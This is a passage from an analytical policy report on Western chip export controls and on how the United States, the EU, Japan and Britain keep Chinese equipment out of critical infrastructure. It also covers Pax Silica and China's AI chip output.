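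European companies could also break one country's rules by obeying another's. Sjoerdsma describes a Chinese decree against foreign laws that apply outside their own countries. Under the decree, China plans to list organizations that help carry out those laws. If ASML serviced a restricted machine without permission, it could lose American suppliers, but if it refused, China could add it to the list.

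Since 2023, the Netherlands and Japan have on their own controlled items that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international forum on exports of arms and sensitive technology, does not cover. CSIS's *New Momentum* therefore goes too far in objecting that they legally cannot. Its practical objection is stronger. BIS has lost many of the officials who negotiated earlier agreements and has cut back its contact with foreign governments, so it may not be able to complete such technical talks in 150 days.

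The United States tried this kind of compulsion in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told companies on their territory to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the current case differs in important ways, since the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security and the allies have had years of warning this time. But the 1982 order concerned a single project, while the MATCH Act has no end date, which gives governments more chances to change their minds.

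### What COCOM achieved

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met regularly in Paris to negotiate common lists of banned goods, including computers, telecom systems, metalworking machines and generating equipment. COCOM was an informal arrangement without a treaty, like today's understanding on chipmaking machines. The members dissolved it in 1994.

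Historians cannot say exactly how much COCOM's embargo on the Soviet Union achieved. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of the lessons of COCOM for controls on China, cites Philip Hanson's conclusion that the embargo "probably" delayed Soviet military development. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits in weapons.

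*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Soviet economic inefficiency was perhaps the most important reason for the West's lead. The Soviet Union often obtained foreign technology but couldn't spread it through its factories or improve on it, which made Western export controls look more effective than they were. Chinese companies are much better at both.

The study identifies three problems that weakened COCOM. One was that the control list kept growing, partly because American officials came to believe that manufacturing know-how mattered more than finished products. A 1976 Defense Department study argued for controls on ordinary computers because their wide use would make Soviet society readier for advanced technology. Allies were less willing to enforce a long list than a short one. American controls on China have also expanded since 2022, from chips and chipmaking machines to memory, software,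 repairs and rented computing power.

Restricted goods also reached the Soviet Union. In 1987, American analysts found that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had violated COCOM's rules by selling the Soviet Union the advanced milling machines that made these propellers possible. When the United States responded to weak enforcement by applying its own controls to allied companies, it caused political crises with the allies whose help it needed.

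COCOM had advantages that the current coalition lacks. Its members shared a fear of the Soviet army and traded little with the Soviet Union, whereas the Dutch and Japanese feel less threatened by China and earn far more from it. But COCOM tried to restrict goods that many companies could supply, while today only ASML sells EUV machines. That makes a ban on EUV machines much easier to maintain than one on etching machines.

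COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, offers little help. Its 42 members, including Russia, keep a common control list and exchange information, but each decides for itself what to export, and the arrangement names no country as a target. The United States has therefore dealt directly with the few governments whose companies make chipmaking machines.

### From the Clean Network to Pax Silica

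Allied governments have found it easier to agree on principles than on binding rules. In 2020 the US State Department launched the Clean Network, a campaign to keep Huawei and other Chinese suppliers out of telecom networks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo soon extended it to app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. Dozens of governments and many telecom companies endorsed it, mostly through non-binding joint statements with the United States. The Biden administration dropped the name, but many countries later restricted Chinese suppliers under their own laws.

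Supporters of the Clean Network could at least check its results, since a phone company either had Huawei equipment or did not. Pax Silica covers far more but requires less. Officials launched it in Washington in December 2025 with a declaration on minerals, energy, chips, AI models, data centers, cables and transport. The text appears with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek", but make almost no specific promises.

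Only two passages deal directly with protecting critical systems. In the first, the signatories acknowledge that it is important to help one another enforce "our respective policies" against outsiders who might gain improper access to, or control over, critical infrastructure or sensitive technologies. The word "respective" leaves each government free to decide whom it distrusts. In the second, they say they want to build trusted networks, including fiber-optic cables and data centers.

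Accounts differ on whether the Netherlands signed Pax Silica at its launch. Bean's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* count it as a member. The Atlantic Council's later *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* reports that the Dutch attended the summit but chose not to sign, despite repeated American requests. The later account is more likely to be right, since it describes the Dutch refusal in detail. If so, the group lacks the country with the most important chipmaking machines. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, has not signed either, and the EU took part in the launch only as a guest.

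The group had grown to 26 signatories by November 2026, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. India, Qatar and Sweden are among those that joined after the launch.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten of the members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The full text, published by Tulsa Today, uses the term "super intelligence". AI researchers usually reserve this term for systems far more capable than people, but President Trump uses it for AI in general, and a footnote states that for some participants it means "artificial intelligence".

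One of the two definitions the signatories agreed on covers sensitive technologies. These are technologies "essential to SI supply chains" whose theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants. The definition also covers technologies whose unauthorized transfer or misuse could pose significant security risks. It includes software, materials and know-how as well as goods, but has no product list or threshold like BIS's TPP score. Two governments could accept it and still disagree about whether to sell China an H200, the more capable Nvidia chip that Washington allows some Chinese customers to buy.

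Critical infrastructure here means the physical and digital systems that support AI supply chains and that the participants' security, economies and essential services depend on. The signatories mention ports, transport, communications and logistics networks, the energy and computer systems that keep them running, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. This definition is narrower than the one in American law. A port that handles chipmaking machines qualifies, as does the power station that supplies it, but a town's water utility or a hospital probably doesn't unless an AI supply chain depends on it. The signatories are concerned about disruption, hostile control and exposure of data.

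The ten governments also resolved to set up working groups, for which they proposed five subjects:

- policies that favor innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- cooperation along the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The last two groups come closest to protecting infrastructure. The declaration sets no deadlines for any group and does not specify what each must produce.

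The United States has offered some money, but it isn't clear how much it has spent. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. That is about one percent of the cost of one advanced chip factory, although the department hopes to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. In August it invited bids for the Silicon Highway, a cargo verification system that would start in Panama and could receive up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm from public records that the department had spent any of the $250 million or chosen a bidder for the Silicon Highway.

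Neither declaration includes inspections, a way to settle disputes or a penalty for a member that ignores it. Membership doesn't exempt a country from American chip controls. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and four days later BIS began requiring a license for AI chips going there.

### What supporters expect and critics doubt

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, expects the new declaration to give its members a common understanding of what they need to protect. Business Today reports that he also wants them to share information about weak points in their supply chains and to create economic hubs that attract investment. Sharing information could be useful even without legal force, because a port authority that learns a supplier caused trouble in another country can act under its own law.

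The Atlantic Council finds two other strengths in Pax Silica. Its members bring specific capabilities, such as Japanese and South Korean manufacturing, Australian minerals and Gulf capital, and it covers the whole supply chain, while earlier initiatives handled minerals, chips and networks separately. The Council still thinks Pax Silica needs a fund for processing minerals in the countries that mine them, easier movement of skilled workers and common standards.

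Elcano is more skeptical and sees a political message without new policies. In its reading, Washington is dividing the world into allies, who help build the supply chain and would have priority in a crisis, and clients, who can buy its products on American terms. But the declarations don't promise priority, so members could not rely on it in a shortage.

Bean doubts that the partners trust Washington to stick with its policy. He says officials organized the launch hurriedly and had no projects to announce. In the same week, the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, while asking allies to reduce their dependence on Chinese technology. Factories and mines take five to ten years to pay off, and the administration has two years left.

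Several members have avoided committing fully to one side. The Standard reported that the leaders of Australia and Singapore met Chinese leaders within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration. Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister emphasized cooperation on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Neither step violates the declaration, and talks on AI safety could reduce risks that export controls do not address. Still, a government that wants good relations with both sides is unlikely to restrict Chinese technology much more than its own law requires.

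China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 16 July 2026, with headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding members. It has since grown to 37 members, mostly developing countries, along with Russia. WAICO promotes "AI for All" and presents itself as a way to keep Western technology companies from monopolizing AI.

The Standard compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but concedes the comparison is loose, because Pax Silica involves no promise of mutual defense. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. WAICO also includes Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, three of the five countries where BIS has just begun to require licenses for AI chips. Their governments have an obvious reason to want a second supplier, and American officials need Malaysia's cooperation to find out who uses the chips in its data centers.

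## How do governments keep Chinese equipment and owners out of critical systems?

The Pax Silica declarations leave each government to decide which suppliers it distrusts, so the binding rules on Chinese equipment and owners are in national law. The United States bars whole types of foreign products from its market. The European Commission wants a single list of high-risk suppliers for all EU countries. Japan reviews each important purchase before the operator makes it. Britain has ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment and can undo the sale of a British company to a foreign buyer.

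### The American list of barred equipment

An executive order of May 2019 allows the Commerce Department to prohibit deals involving information technology from companies linked to a "foreign adversary". The department has used this power against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and against Chinese software in connected cars. It also drafted restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centers. *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit* (Alper, 2026) reported that the department shelved them after Presidents Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in October 2025, when China promised to delay limits on exports of rare-earth minerals. The department also halted planned bans on China Telecom's American business and on TP-Link's routers, and managers told staff to "focus on Iran and Russia".

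The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, has since done much of this work instead. Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's activity raises serious questions about what the Commerce Department's office is now for.

The FCC can block equipment from the US market because it regulates radio signals. Almost all electronic equipment emits some radio energy, if only as a side effect, so most devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them. A 2021 law forbids the FCC to authorize anything on its Covered List, which names communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Mondaq's *The FCC's Next Move On Supply Chain Security* explains that the FCC cannot add a product on its own initiative. Security officials elsewhere in the government must first determine that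 the product poses such a risk.

An article from a Chinese news site, 观察者网's *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), traces how the list grew out of a 2018 law that stopped federal agencies from buying from five Chinese companies:

| Added to the list | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua |
| 2022 | Services of several Chinese telecom carriers; Kaspersky |
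| December 2025 | Foreign-made drones and their critical components |
| March 2026 | Foreign-made consumer routers |
| July 2026 | Foreign-made power inverters that connect to the grid, and advanced robots |

The early entries named companies, while those since December 2025 cover almost all foreign-made products in a category. An American company that assembles its inverters in Mexico faces the same ban as a Chinese company. The entries do not mention China, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes them as clearly aimed at Chinese goods.

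Manufacturers can apply for an exemption. They must disclose their owners and suppliers, which helps officials judge the risk, and submit a plan for moving production to the United States. The relocation plan has less to do with security, since a factory in Germany doesn't give Beijing access to the American grid. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that 71 companies had obtained exemptions by late November and had together promised $4.4 billion of investment and 4,700 American jobs. Officials now decide in 24 days on average.

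Since 13 October the FCC has also refused to authorize products that contain chips or similar parts from a named company. It has blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter over chips made by HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Manufacturers have no complete list of the subsidiaries to avoid, and Huawei's 2023 filing to the FCC left out HiSilicon.

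Some video equipment is banned only for certain uses, such as guarding critical infrastructure. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's first definition of "critical infrastructure", and the agency now follows the definitions in existing law and those of the Department of Homeland Security, according to Mondaq's *FCC Expands Supply Chain Bans*.

### What became of the data center ban?

In August 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC had taken up an idea the Commerce Department had shelved and was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers (*Trump administration drafts curbs on new Chinese data center components*, carried by The Indian Express). These small modules convert electrical signals into light and back so that data can travel through fiber-optic cables between the machines in a data center. An AI data center may need hundreds of thousands of them.

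Officials feared that Chinese manufacturers could use transceivers to steal data, install malware or shut down a data center. They also wanted to act before Chinese parts became as hard to remove as Huawei's equipment had been.

However, Chinese companies already have two-thirds of the world market, and the largest of them, Zhongji Innolight, counts leading American cloud companies among its customers. Executives from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Cisco went to the White House to object. They warned that complying could take American firms up to ten years, according to another Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). The main American manufacturers, Coherent and Lumentum, make competitive products but not enough of them.

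By 18 November the ban was moving forward again, partly because a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had strengthened calls in Washington for a harder line on China, but officials could still drop it. The categories that Steptoe listed a week later still did not include transceivers. The October rule on components does not affect Innolight either, because the company is not on the FCC's list.

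If the ban takes effect as Reuters described it, it will cover only new models. Operators could keep buying the Chinese transceivers they use today, which makes the ten-year estimate look high. But AI companies move to faster links every few years, and they would soon need models that the FCC could not authorize.

ChinaTalk's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* argues that the security case is real but far narrower than the rule. A transceiver contains a processor and software, so its manufacturer could hide code in it. But it has no internet connection of its own, so stolen data would have to leave through the data center's other equipment. The data would be of little use to a spy if the operator encrypts its traffic. Sabotage, such as making thousands of transceivers fail on the same day, is easier to imagine.

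The ban might also expose data centers to another kind of pressure. American companies need indium phosphide to make their own transceivers, and executives warned at the White House that China could restrict its export. With the ban, the United States would depend on China for the material instead of the finished module, and China could cut off new supplies of either.

The FCC also revoked China Telecom's license to offer phone services in the United States in 2021, but Chinese carriers could still run data centers and exchange internet traffic there without that license. In November 2026, hours after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, the FCC voted to restrict these carriers' direct access to American phone numbers. China's commerce ministry called on Washington to withdraw the decision. The FCC is considering measures to stop the carriers from connecting to American networks and running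 data centers in the country, according to Tiền Phong's *Mâu thuẫn Mỹ*.

### Paying small carriers to remove Huawei

A ban on new products doesn't remove equipment already in use. In March 2020, Congress created a program, usually called "rip and replace", that reimburses smaller carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of Huawei and ZTE equipment.

The carriers' approved estimates came to $4.98 billion, but Congress provided only $1.9 billion, or 38 percent. In December 2024, it authorized the FCC to borrow the remaining $3.08 billion. Carriers with up to two million customers then received funding for their full estimates and had until 8 May 2026 to finish.

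Carriers had finished removing Chinese equipment in only 53 of 126 projects by mid-June, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Six months earlier they had finished 13, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The sudden progress suggests that carriers had mainly lacked money and a firm deadline.

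Carriers also blamed late deliveries, bad weather and a shortage of workers. One of them, Country Wireless, lost its installation crew and could not get another until September. The FCC gave it until 8 November, the extended deadline most of the others already had, according to an FCC order. Level 3, a much larger network operator, has until May 2027 and will get less than 30 percent of its costs back.

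More than six years after Congress ordered the program, the United States is still removing Chinese equipment from networks that serve a small share of its people. The FCC has to rely partly on carriers to certify that they have finished the work. In May, it proposed fining Stealth Communications $14,000 for refusing to let inspectors into two sites.

### Europe's plan to name countries

The EU's first step, its 5G toolbox of January 2020, recommended but did not require that governments restrict high-risk suppliers in the sensitive parts of mobile networks. Fewer than half of the member states acted on it, according to Mondaq. Some may have neglected the problem, while others may have concluded that their own risk was small. Germany, one of the largest markets, agreed with its operators only in 2024 to remove Chinese components from the cores of 5G networks by the end of 2026 and from important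 management systems by the end of 2029.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the advice with binding law, in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act known as CSA2. Its original version would have worked in four steps:

1. The Commission, or at least three member states, requests an EU-wide risk assessment of a supply chain, such as equipment for mobile networks. The assessors identify the most important components, the likely attackers and the weak points.
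2. If the assessment suggests that a foreign country poses a serious and structural risk, the Commission examines that country and may designate it as a cybersecurity concern.
3. The Commission identifies suppliers that have their base in the country or have owners there, and puts them on a list of high-risk suppliers.
4. Operators of essential services may no longer install these suppliers' components in the most important parts of their systems, and may have to remove the ones they have. Mobile operators get at most 36 months from the publication of the list.

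Le Monde Informatique's *l'UE renoncerait à classer la Chine parmi les pays à risque* (2026) describes who can start an assessment and the 36-month limit. Listed suppliers would also lose their European security certificates and face restrictions on public contracts and EU funding.

The second step covers "non-technical" risks, which concern the laws and government under which a supplier operates, so the Commission could list a company without finding a flaw in any of its products. The company could apply for an exemption if it showed how it would prevent its home state from influencing it. One objection, in a Mondaq article, is that two equally secure products could receive very different treatment because of their makers' nationality. The telecom standards body ETSI has said the plan could shut out capable contributors.

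In the last week of November 2026 the member governments agreed to drop the second step. The decision was a defeat for Commission officials who thought it necessary to name whole countries, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026), which relayed Politico's report. The governments acted mainly out of fear of Chinese retaliation. China had called the plan blatant protectionism and promised "necessary measures", and the Dutch government had asked the EU to take possible countermeasures into account. Germany and Spain had led the opposition since the spring, according to *Germany, Spain reportedly push back on European plan to ban Chinese firms*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' summary of a Bloomberg report.

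Some governments also doubted that the EU had the authority to tell every member state which countries to distrust. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and this comes close to a national security decision, even if the Commission calls it market regulation. Several governments asked the Council's lawyers for an opinion.

The governments kept supplier bans. The Czech government proposed assessing companies one by one, and France, Belgium and the Netherlands favored similar approaches. But the tests for countries stay in the text and will apply to companies instead. Officials will ask whether a company's home state can access its data, whether that state's courts are independent and how the state treats newly found security flaws. The Czech commentary *Brusel couvá. Plošný zákaz čínských technologií neprojde, státy chtějí posuzovat jednotlivé firmy* (iDNES.cz) points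 out that no company can change its country's laws. These criteria could therefore produce a blacklist of Chinese firms without the diplomatic embarrassment of a blacklist of countries.

The change still matters because the Commission would have to build a case against each supplier, and smaller Chinese companies might escape attention for years. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, thinks that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026).

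The law is still far from taking effect. Governments want a common position by the end of the year, and the Parliament is due to vote in February. Both then have to negotiate with the Commission. If the law took effect at the start of 2028 and the list appeared a year later, mobile operators would have until the start of 2032, twelve years after the toolbox.

The operators object mainly to the cost. Their trade association, GSMA, estimates that removing high-risk equipment from Europe's mobile, fixed and transport networks would cost €30 billion to €40 billion and make new equipment about a quarter more expensive. The removal cost equals roughly a quarter of the €141 billion that operators have spent on their networks since 2021. Science and Technology Daily, another Chinese state newspaper, reports in *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* that the chief executives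 of 17 operators warned in the autumn that the cost could use up money they need for 5G and 6G. Customers could also have dropped calls and weaker indoor coverage during the work.

These figures come from companies that would have to pay, and some of the equipment would need replacing within a few years anyway. The argument about competition is stronger. Huawei and ZTE hold about 32 percent of the European market, and Ericsson and Nokia have most of the rest. Without the Chinese companies, many operators would have only two suppliers to choose from, and a serious flaw in one supplier's software could affect half the continent.

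### Japan checks each purchase in advance

Japan's law requires designated operators to report their suppliers in advance, rather than using a blacklist. For example, if a designated power company wants to replace the computer system that balances supply and demand on its grid, it must first tell its minister who will supply the system, who makes the important components and which outside firms will maintain it. It must also report who owns the supplier, the nationality of the supplier's directors and how much of the supplier's business depends on foreign governments.

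The company must then wait up to 30 days while officials decide whether someone abroad is highly likely to use the system to interrupt the power supply. They can shorten the wait, or extend it to four months in difficult cases. If they find a serious risk, the minister recommends changes, such as a different component or closer supervision of maintenance staff, or advises the company to cancel the purchase. A company that refuses without good reason can receive a binding order. Anyone who disobeys the order risks up to two years in prison or a fine of up to one million yen, only a few thousand dollars.

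Unlike a general ban, this approach lets officials see how an operator will use a product, so they can allow a Chinese sensor in one place and refuse a Chinese control system in another. They can also set conditions, whereas the FCC must either authorize or refuse a product. The law applies to suppliers from every country, which gives Beijing less to retaliate against.

The screening's weakness is that it covers only new purchases by designated companies. Operators did not have to report equipment installed before the screening began in May 2024. If circumstances change after an approved system is in use, for example because a crisis with China worsens, a minister can recommend an inspection or a new maintenance contractor.

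There is little evidence of the law's effect, partly because notifications are confidential. Operators can also consult officials informally beforehand, so a company may drop a doubtful supplier without outsiders knowing. Ministers have not publicly barred any supplier by name. In telecoms, at least, the law mostly confirmed what informal pressure had achieved. The largest phone companies had already turned away from Huawei after the government tightened its own purchasing rules in December 2018, and SoftBank replaced Huawei equipment in its 4G network.

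Businesses have complained mostly about paperwork. A power company may have to ask a foreign supplier for the nationality of its directors, and the supplier may have to ask the same of the companies that make its components. These checks cost far less than replacing a network, but they also apply to purchases that carry no risk.

### Britain and Huawei

Britain knew more about Huawei's equipment than any other Western government. From 2010 a center in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and British intelligence officials oversaw, examined the company's software. The center's oversight board found serious and persistent defects. In 2019 it reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not think Chinese state interference had caused them. The defects came from poor code written by Huawei's engineers, and any skilled attacker could exploit them.

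In January 2020 the UK government decided it could manage the risk of using Huawei equipment. It barred Huawei from the sensitive core of 5G networks, where operators control calls and data, and limited it to 35 percent of the rest. Six months later the government reversed the decision, largely because of an American export control. In May 2020 BIS had used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, and that it could no longer give enough assurance about their security.

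The case is a rare direct connection between chip controls and the security of critical infrastructure. The controls made a supplier's future equipment harder to trust, which persuaded an ally to remove the supplier's equipment. They did not take away anyone's means of attack, which is the benefit officials usually describe.

British ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. They estimated that the decision would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Parliament gave ministers the legal power to enforce these rules in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, and in October 2022 ministers sent binding directions to 35 operators.

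Operators have missed some of the interim dates. The government moved the deadline for removing Huawei from network cores from January 2023 to the end of that year after operators asked for more time. BT, whose mobile network had relied heavily on Huawei, missed the new deadline, though it had moved nearly all its core traffic to other equipment by then. BT expected the change to cost about £500 million. The deadline for removing Huawei from 5G altogether is a year away. It does not apply to fixed broadband, where operators can keep some Huawei equipment.

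Britain regulates owners under a separate law, the National Security and Investment Act. Since January 2022 it has required buyers to notify the government before they take more than 25 percent of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, including energy, transport, communications and data infrastructure. A deal that goes ahead without approval is void. The government can also examine deals that nobody has notified, for up to five years after they close, and order the buyer to sell.

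In December 2022, for example, ministers ordered LetterOne, an investment company with Russian founders under sanctions, to sell all of Upp, a broadband company in eastern England, because of the risk to national security. Virgin Media O2 bought Upp the following year. The most prominent order against a Chinese-owned buyer concerned a Welsh chip factory that belonged to Nexperia.

In the law's first full financial year, the government received 866 notifications and issued 15 final orders, five of which blocked or reversed a deal. Ministers restricted fewer than two percent of notified deals, though some buyers presumably stayed away because they expected a refusal. Sometimes the government buys out an owner instead, as in 2022, when it paid about £100 million to remove the Chinese state company CGN from the planned Sizewell C nuclear power station. CGN kept its minority stake in Hinkley Point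 C, which was already under construction.

### A proven route or a possible one?

None of these laws requires officials to show that a supplier has sabotaged or spied on anyone:

| Law | What officials must find | Equipment already in use |
|---|---|---|
| FCC list | An unacceptable risk to national security | Mostly stays; operators can also keep buying old models |
| EU proposal, as governments now want it | A serious non-technical risk from a supplier | Operators may have to remove it from important systems |
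| Japan's screening | A high likelihood that someone abroad will use the equipment to disrupt a service | Stays, but ministers can recommend checks if circumstances change |
| British telecom directions | A national security need, and proportionate demands | Operators must remove Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027 |

There is little public evidence that Chinese manufacturers have abused their equipment. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that a Huawei software update had let Chinese spies into an Australian network in 2012, but Huawei denied it and no government has published proof. The Chinese hacking groups Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon mostly broke in through American products, such as outdated Cisco routers. Governments acted against Huawei antennas before those routers, so their bans were not limited to proven routes of attack.

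The evidence on solar inverters is stronger. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and several other countries and displayed a message that owners could not use them there. The cause was apparently a commercial dispute over who could sell them, but the episode showed that a manufacturer in China could switch off equipment in other countries. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters.

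Supporters of the bans can reasonably answer demands for proof by pointing out that a supplier that behaves well now may later be forced to help the Chinese state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Since 2021, companies in China have also had to report newly discovered software flaws to the government within 48 hours, often before customers can fix them. A clean record or a thorough inspection does not rule out future risk, because the manufacturer can change the software in a later update.

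Equipment takes years to replace, which strengthens the argument for acting before there is proof. American carriers have needed more than six years, and Britain gave its operators seven. If a government waited for proof, such as China using its suppliers to attack during a crisis over Taiwan, the equipment would remain in place for years afterward.

But the argument applies to every Chinese product with a processor, from port cranes to baby monitors, so a government cannot use it to decide where to begin. It also applies to American suppliers, whose government has already ordered companies to cut off foreign customers. Chinese officials use the same reasoning to justify their own ban on foreign chips.

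A government can narrow down which equipment to restrict by asking what a manufacturer could do under orders that an ordinary hacker could not. A manufacturer with a permanent connection to its inverters could do a great deal more, especially if it has sold millions of them. The difference is much smaller for a transceiver, and smaller still for a part with no software. Owning a data center or a telecom company gives lawful access to staff, buildings and records that is hard to get otherwise.

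The case for removing equipment also depends on the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that sabotage through Chinese telecom equipment would cost the EU €500 billion. Spending €35 billion on removal is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that damage by more than seven percentage points. If the chance is 10 percent, but China could do the same damage by another route half the time, removal lowers it by only five points and is not worth the price. If the chance is 20 percent, removal lowers it by ten points and is worth the price. The calculation leaves out espionage, which would strengthen the case for removal. It also leaves out the money operators would save by replacing the equipment only when it wears out, though the risk would then last longer.

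Equipment already in use poses a further problem because the manufacturer's updates can either protect it or compromise it. When the FCC added foreign-made routers to its list, it planned to let existing models receive software updates only until 2027. In May 2026 it extended the date to 2029 after talks with industry, according to CE Pro's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029* (2026). A Chinese manufacturer could use an update to take over millions of home routers. Without updates, however, the routers would accumulate known flaws, and Volt Typhoon used such neglected routers to hide its traffic.

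## Have the controls held back Chinese AI?

Chip controls can protect critical systems only if they leave China with less AI capacity than it would otherwise have had. The effect could appear in the number of AI chips Chinese factories make, in the total computing power of Chinese companies, or in the quality of their models. There is strong evidence of a chip shortage. Chinese models trail American ones by a couple of weeks to ten months, depending on the test, but nobody knows how much of that gap the controls caused.

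### How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, and SMIC manufactures them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei aims to produce about 750,000 units of its main current chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026, and expects about $12 billion in AI processor revenue that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The production figure is a target and the revenue forecast is based on orders from firms such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, so neither measures actual output.

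The two figures are at least consistent. The Russian news site CNews, relaying Reuters in *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026), reports that a 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan early in the year and more than 80,000 by September. At those prices, 750,000 chips would bring in $6.7 billion to $8.9 billion, leaving a plausible remainder for Huawei's other chips.

When Huawei announced the 950PR in September 2025, it promised 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 8,000, about half the H100's 15,832. By that measure, Huawei's target for the year equals roughly 380,000 H100s, enough for about sixty training runs of 10²⁵ operations at once. But the 950PR is better suited to running models than to training them. Huawei planned to release a version for training, the 950DT, in the last quarter of 2026.

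Market analysts projected that domestic chips would reach half of China's AI chip market this year. Reuters estimates that market at about $50 billion. At that size, Huawei would have about a quarter of it, and other Chinese designers such as Cambricon would have to sell $13 billion worth of chips to bring the domestic share to half. The projection may be too low, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said his company's share of that market is zero.

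Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market is a poor guide to whether the controls work, however, because it rises when imports fall. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought 100 chips without controls, 10 of them domestic, and now buy 50, of which 25 are domestic. The domestic share is 50 percent instead of 10, but the country adds only half as much computing power as it would have.

### What limits production?

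SMIC makes the 950PR on a 7-nanometer-class process without EUV machines, and it gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Large chips suffer most from this, because a bigger area is more likely to contain a flaw. Engineers often estimate the share of chips that work, called the yield, with this formula:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimeter × chip area)

About 90 chips of 6 square centimeters each fit on a standard wafer. A factory with 0.1 defects per square centimeter gets a yield of 55 percent, or about 50 working chips per wafer. A factory with three times as many defects gets 17 percent, or about 15 chips. These defect rates are illustrative, since SMIC doesn't publish its own.

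Even at 15 chips per wafer, Huawei would need only 50,000 wafers for its 750,000 chips. SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometer output fivefold over two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting output of about 20,000 a month, or 240,000 a year. The 950PR would use about a fifth of that. SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips on these lines, and its real yield may be worse than 17 percent, but the calculation suggests that something besides the number of wafers is holding Huawei back.

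High-bandwidth memory is the most likely bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. No Chinese company makes it in volume yet, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). CXMT, the leading Chinese maker of working memory, tested one generation of high-bandwidth memory in 2025 and planned to start production in 2026. Huawei has said its 950 series uses two memory designs of its own, but not who manufactures them or where. A Reuters source said that since the United States tightened its memory controls in December 2024, Chinese companies have bought advanced SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron memory on the grey market at higher prices.

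Chinese AI chips have become more expensive, partly because of the controls. Prices rose by 20 to 50 percent within two months in the summer of 2026, and the 950DT now lists at more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000. Prices also rose because AI companies' purchases have made memory scarce worldwide, and because Chinese demand for the 950PR jumped after DeepSeek released a model in April that was optimized for Huawei's chips.

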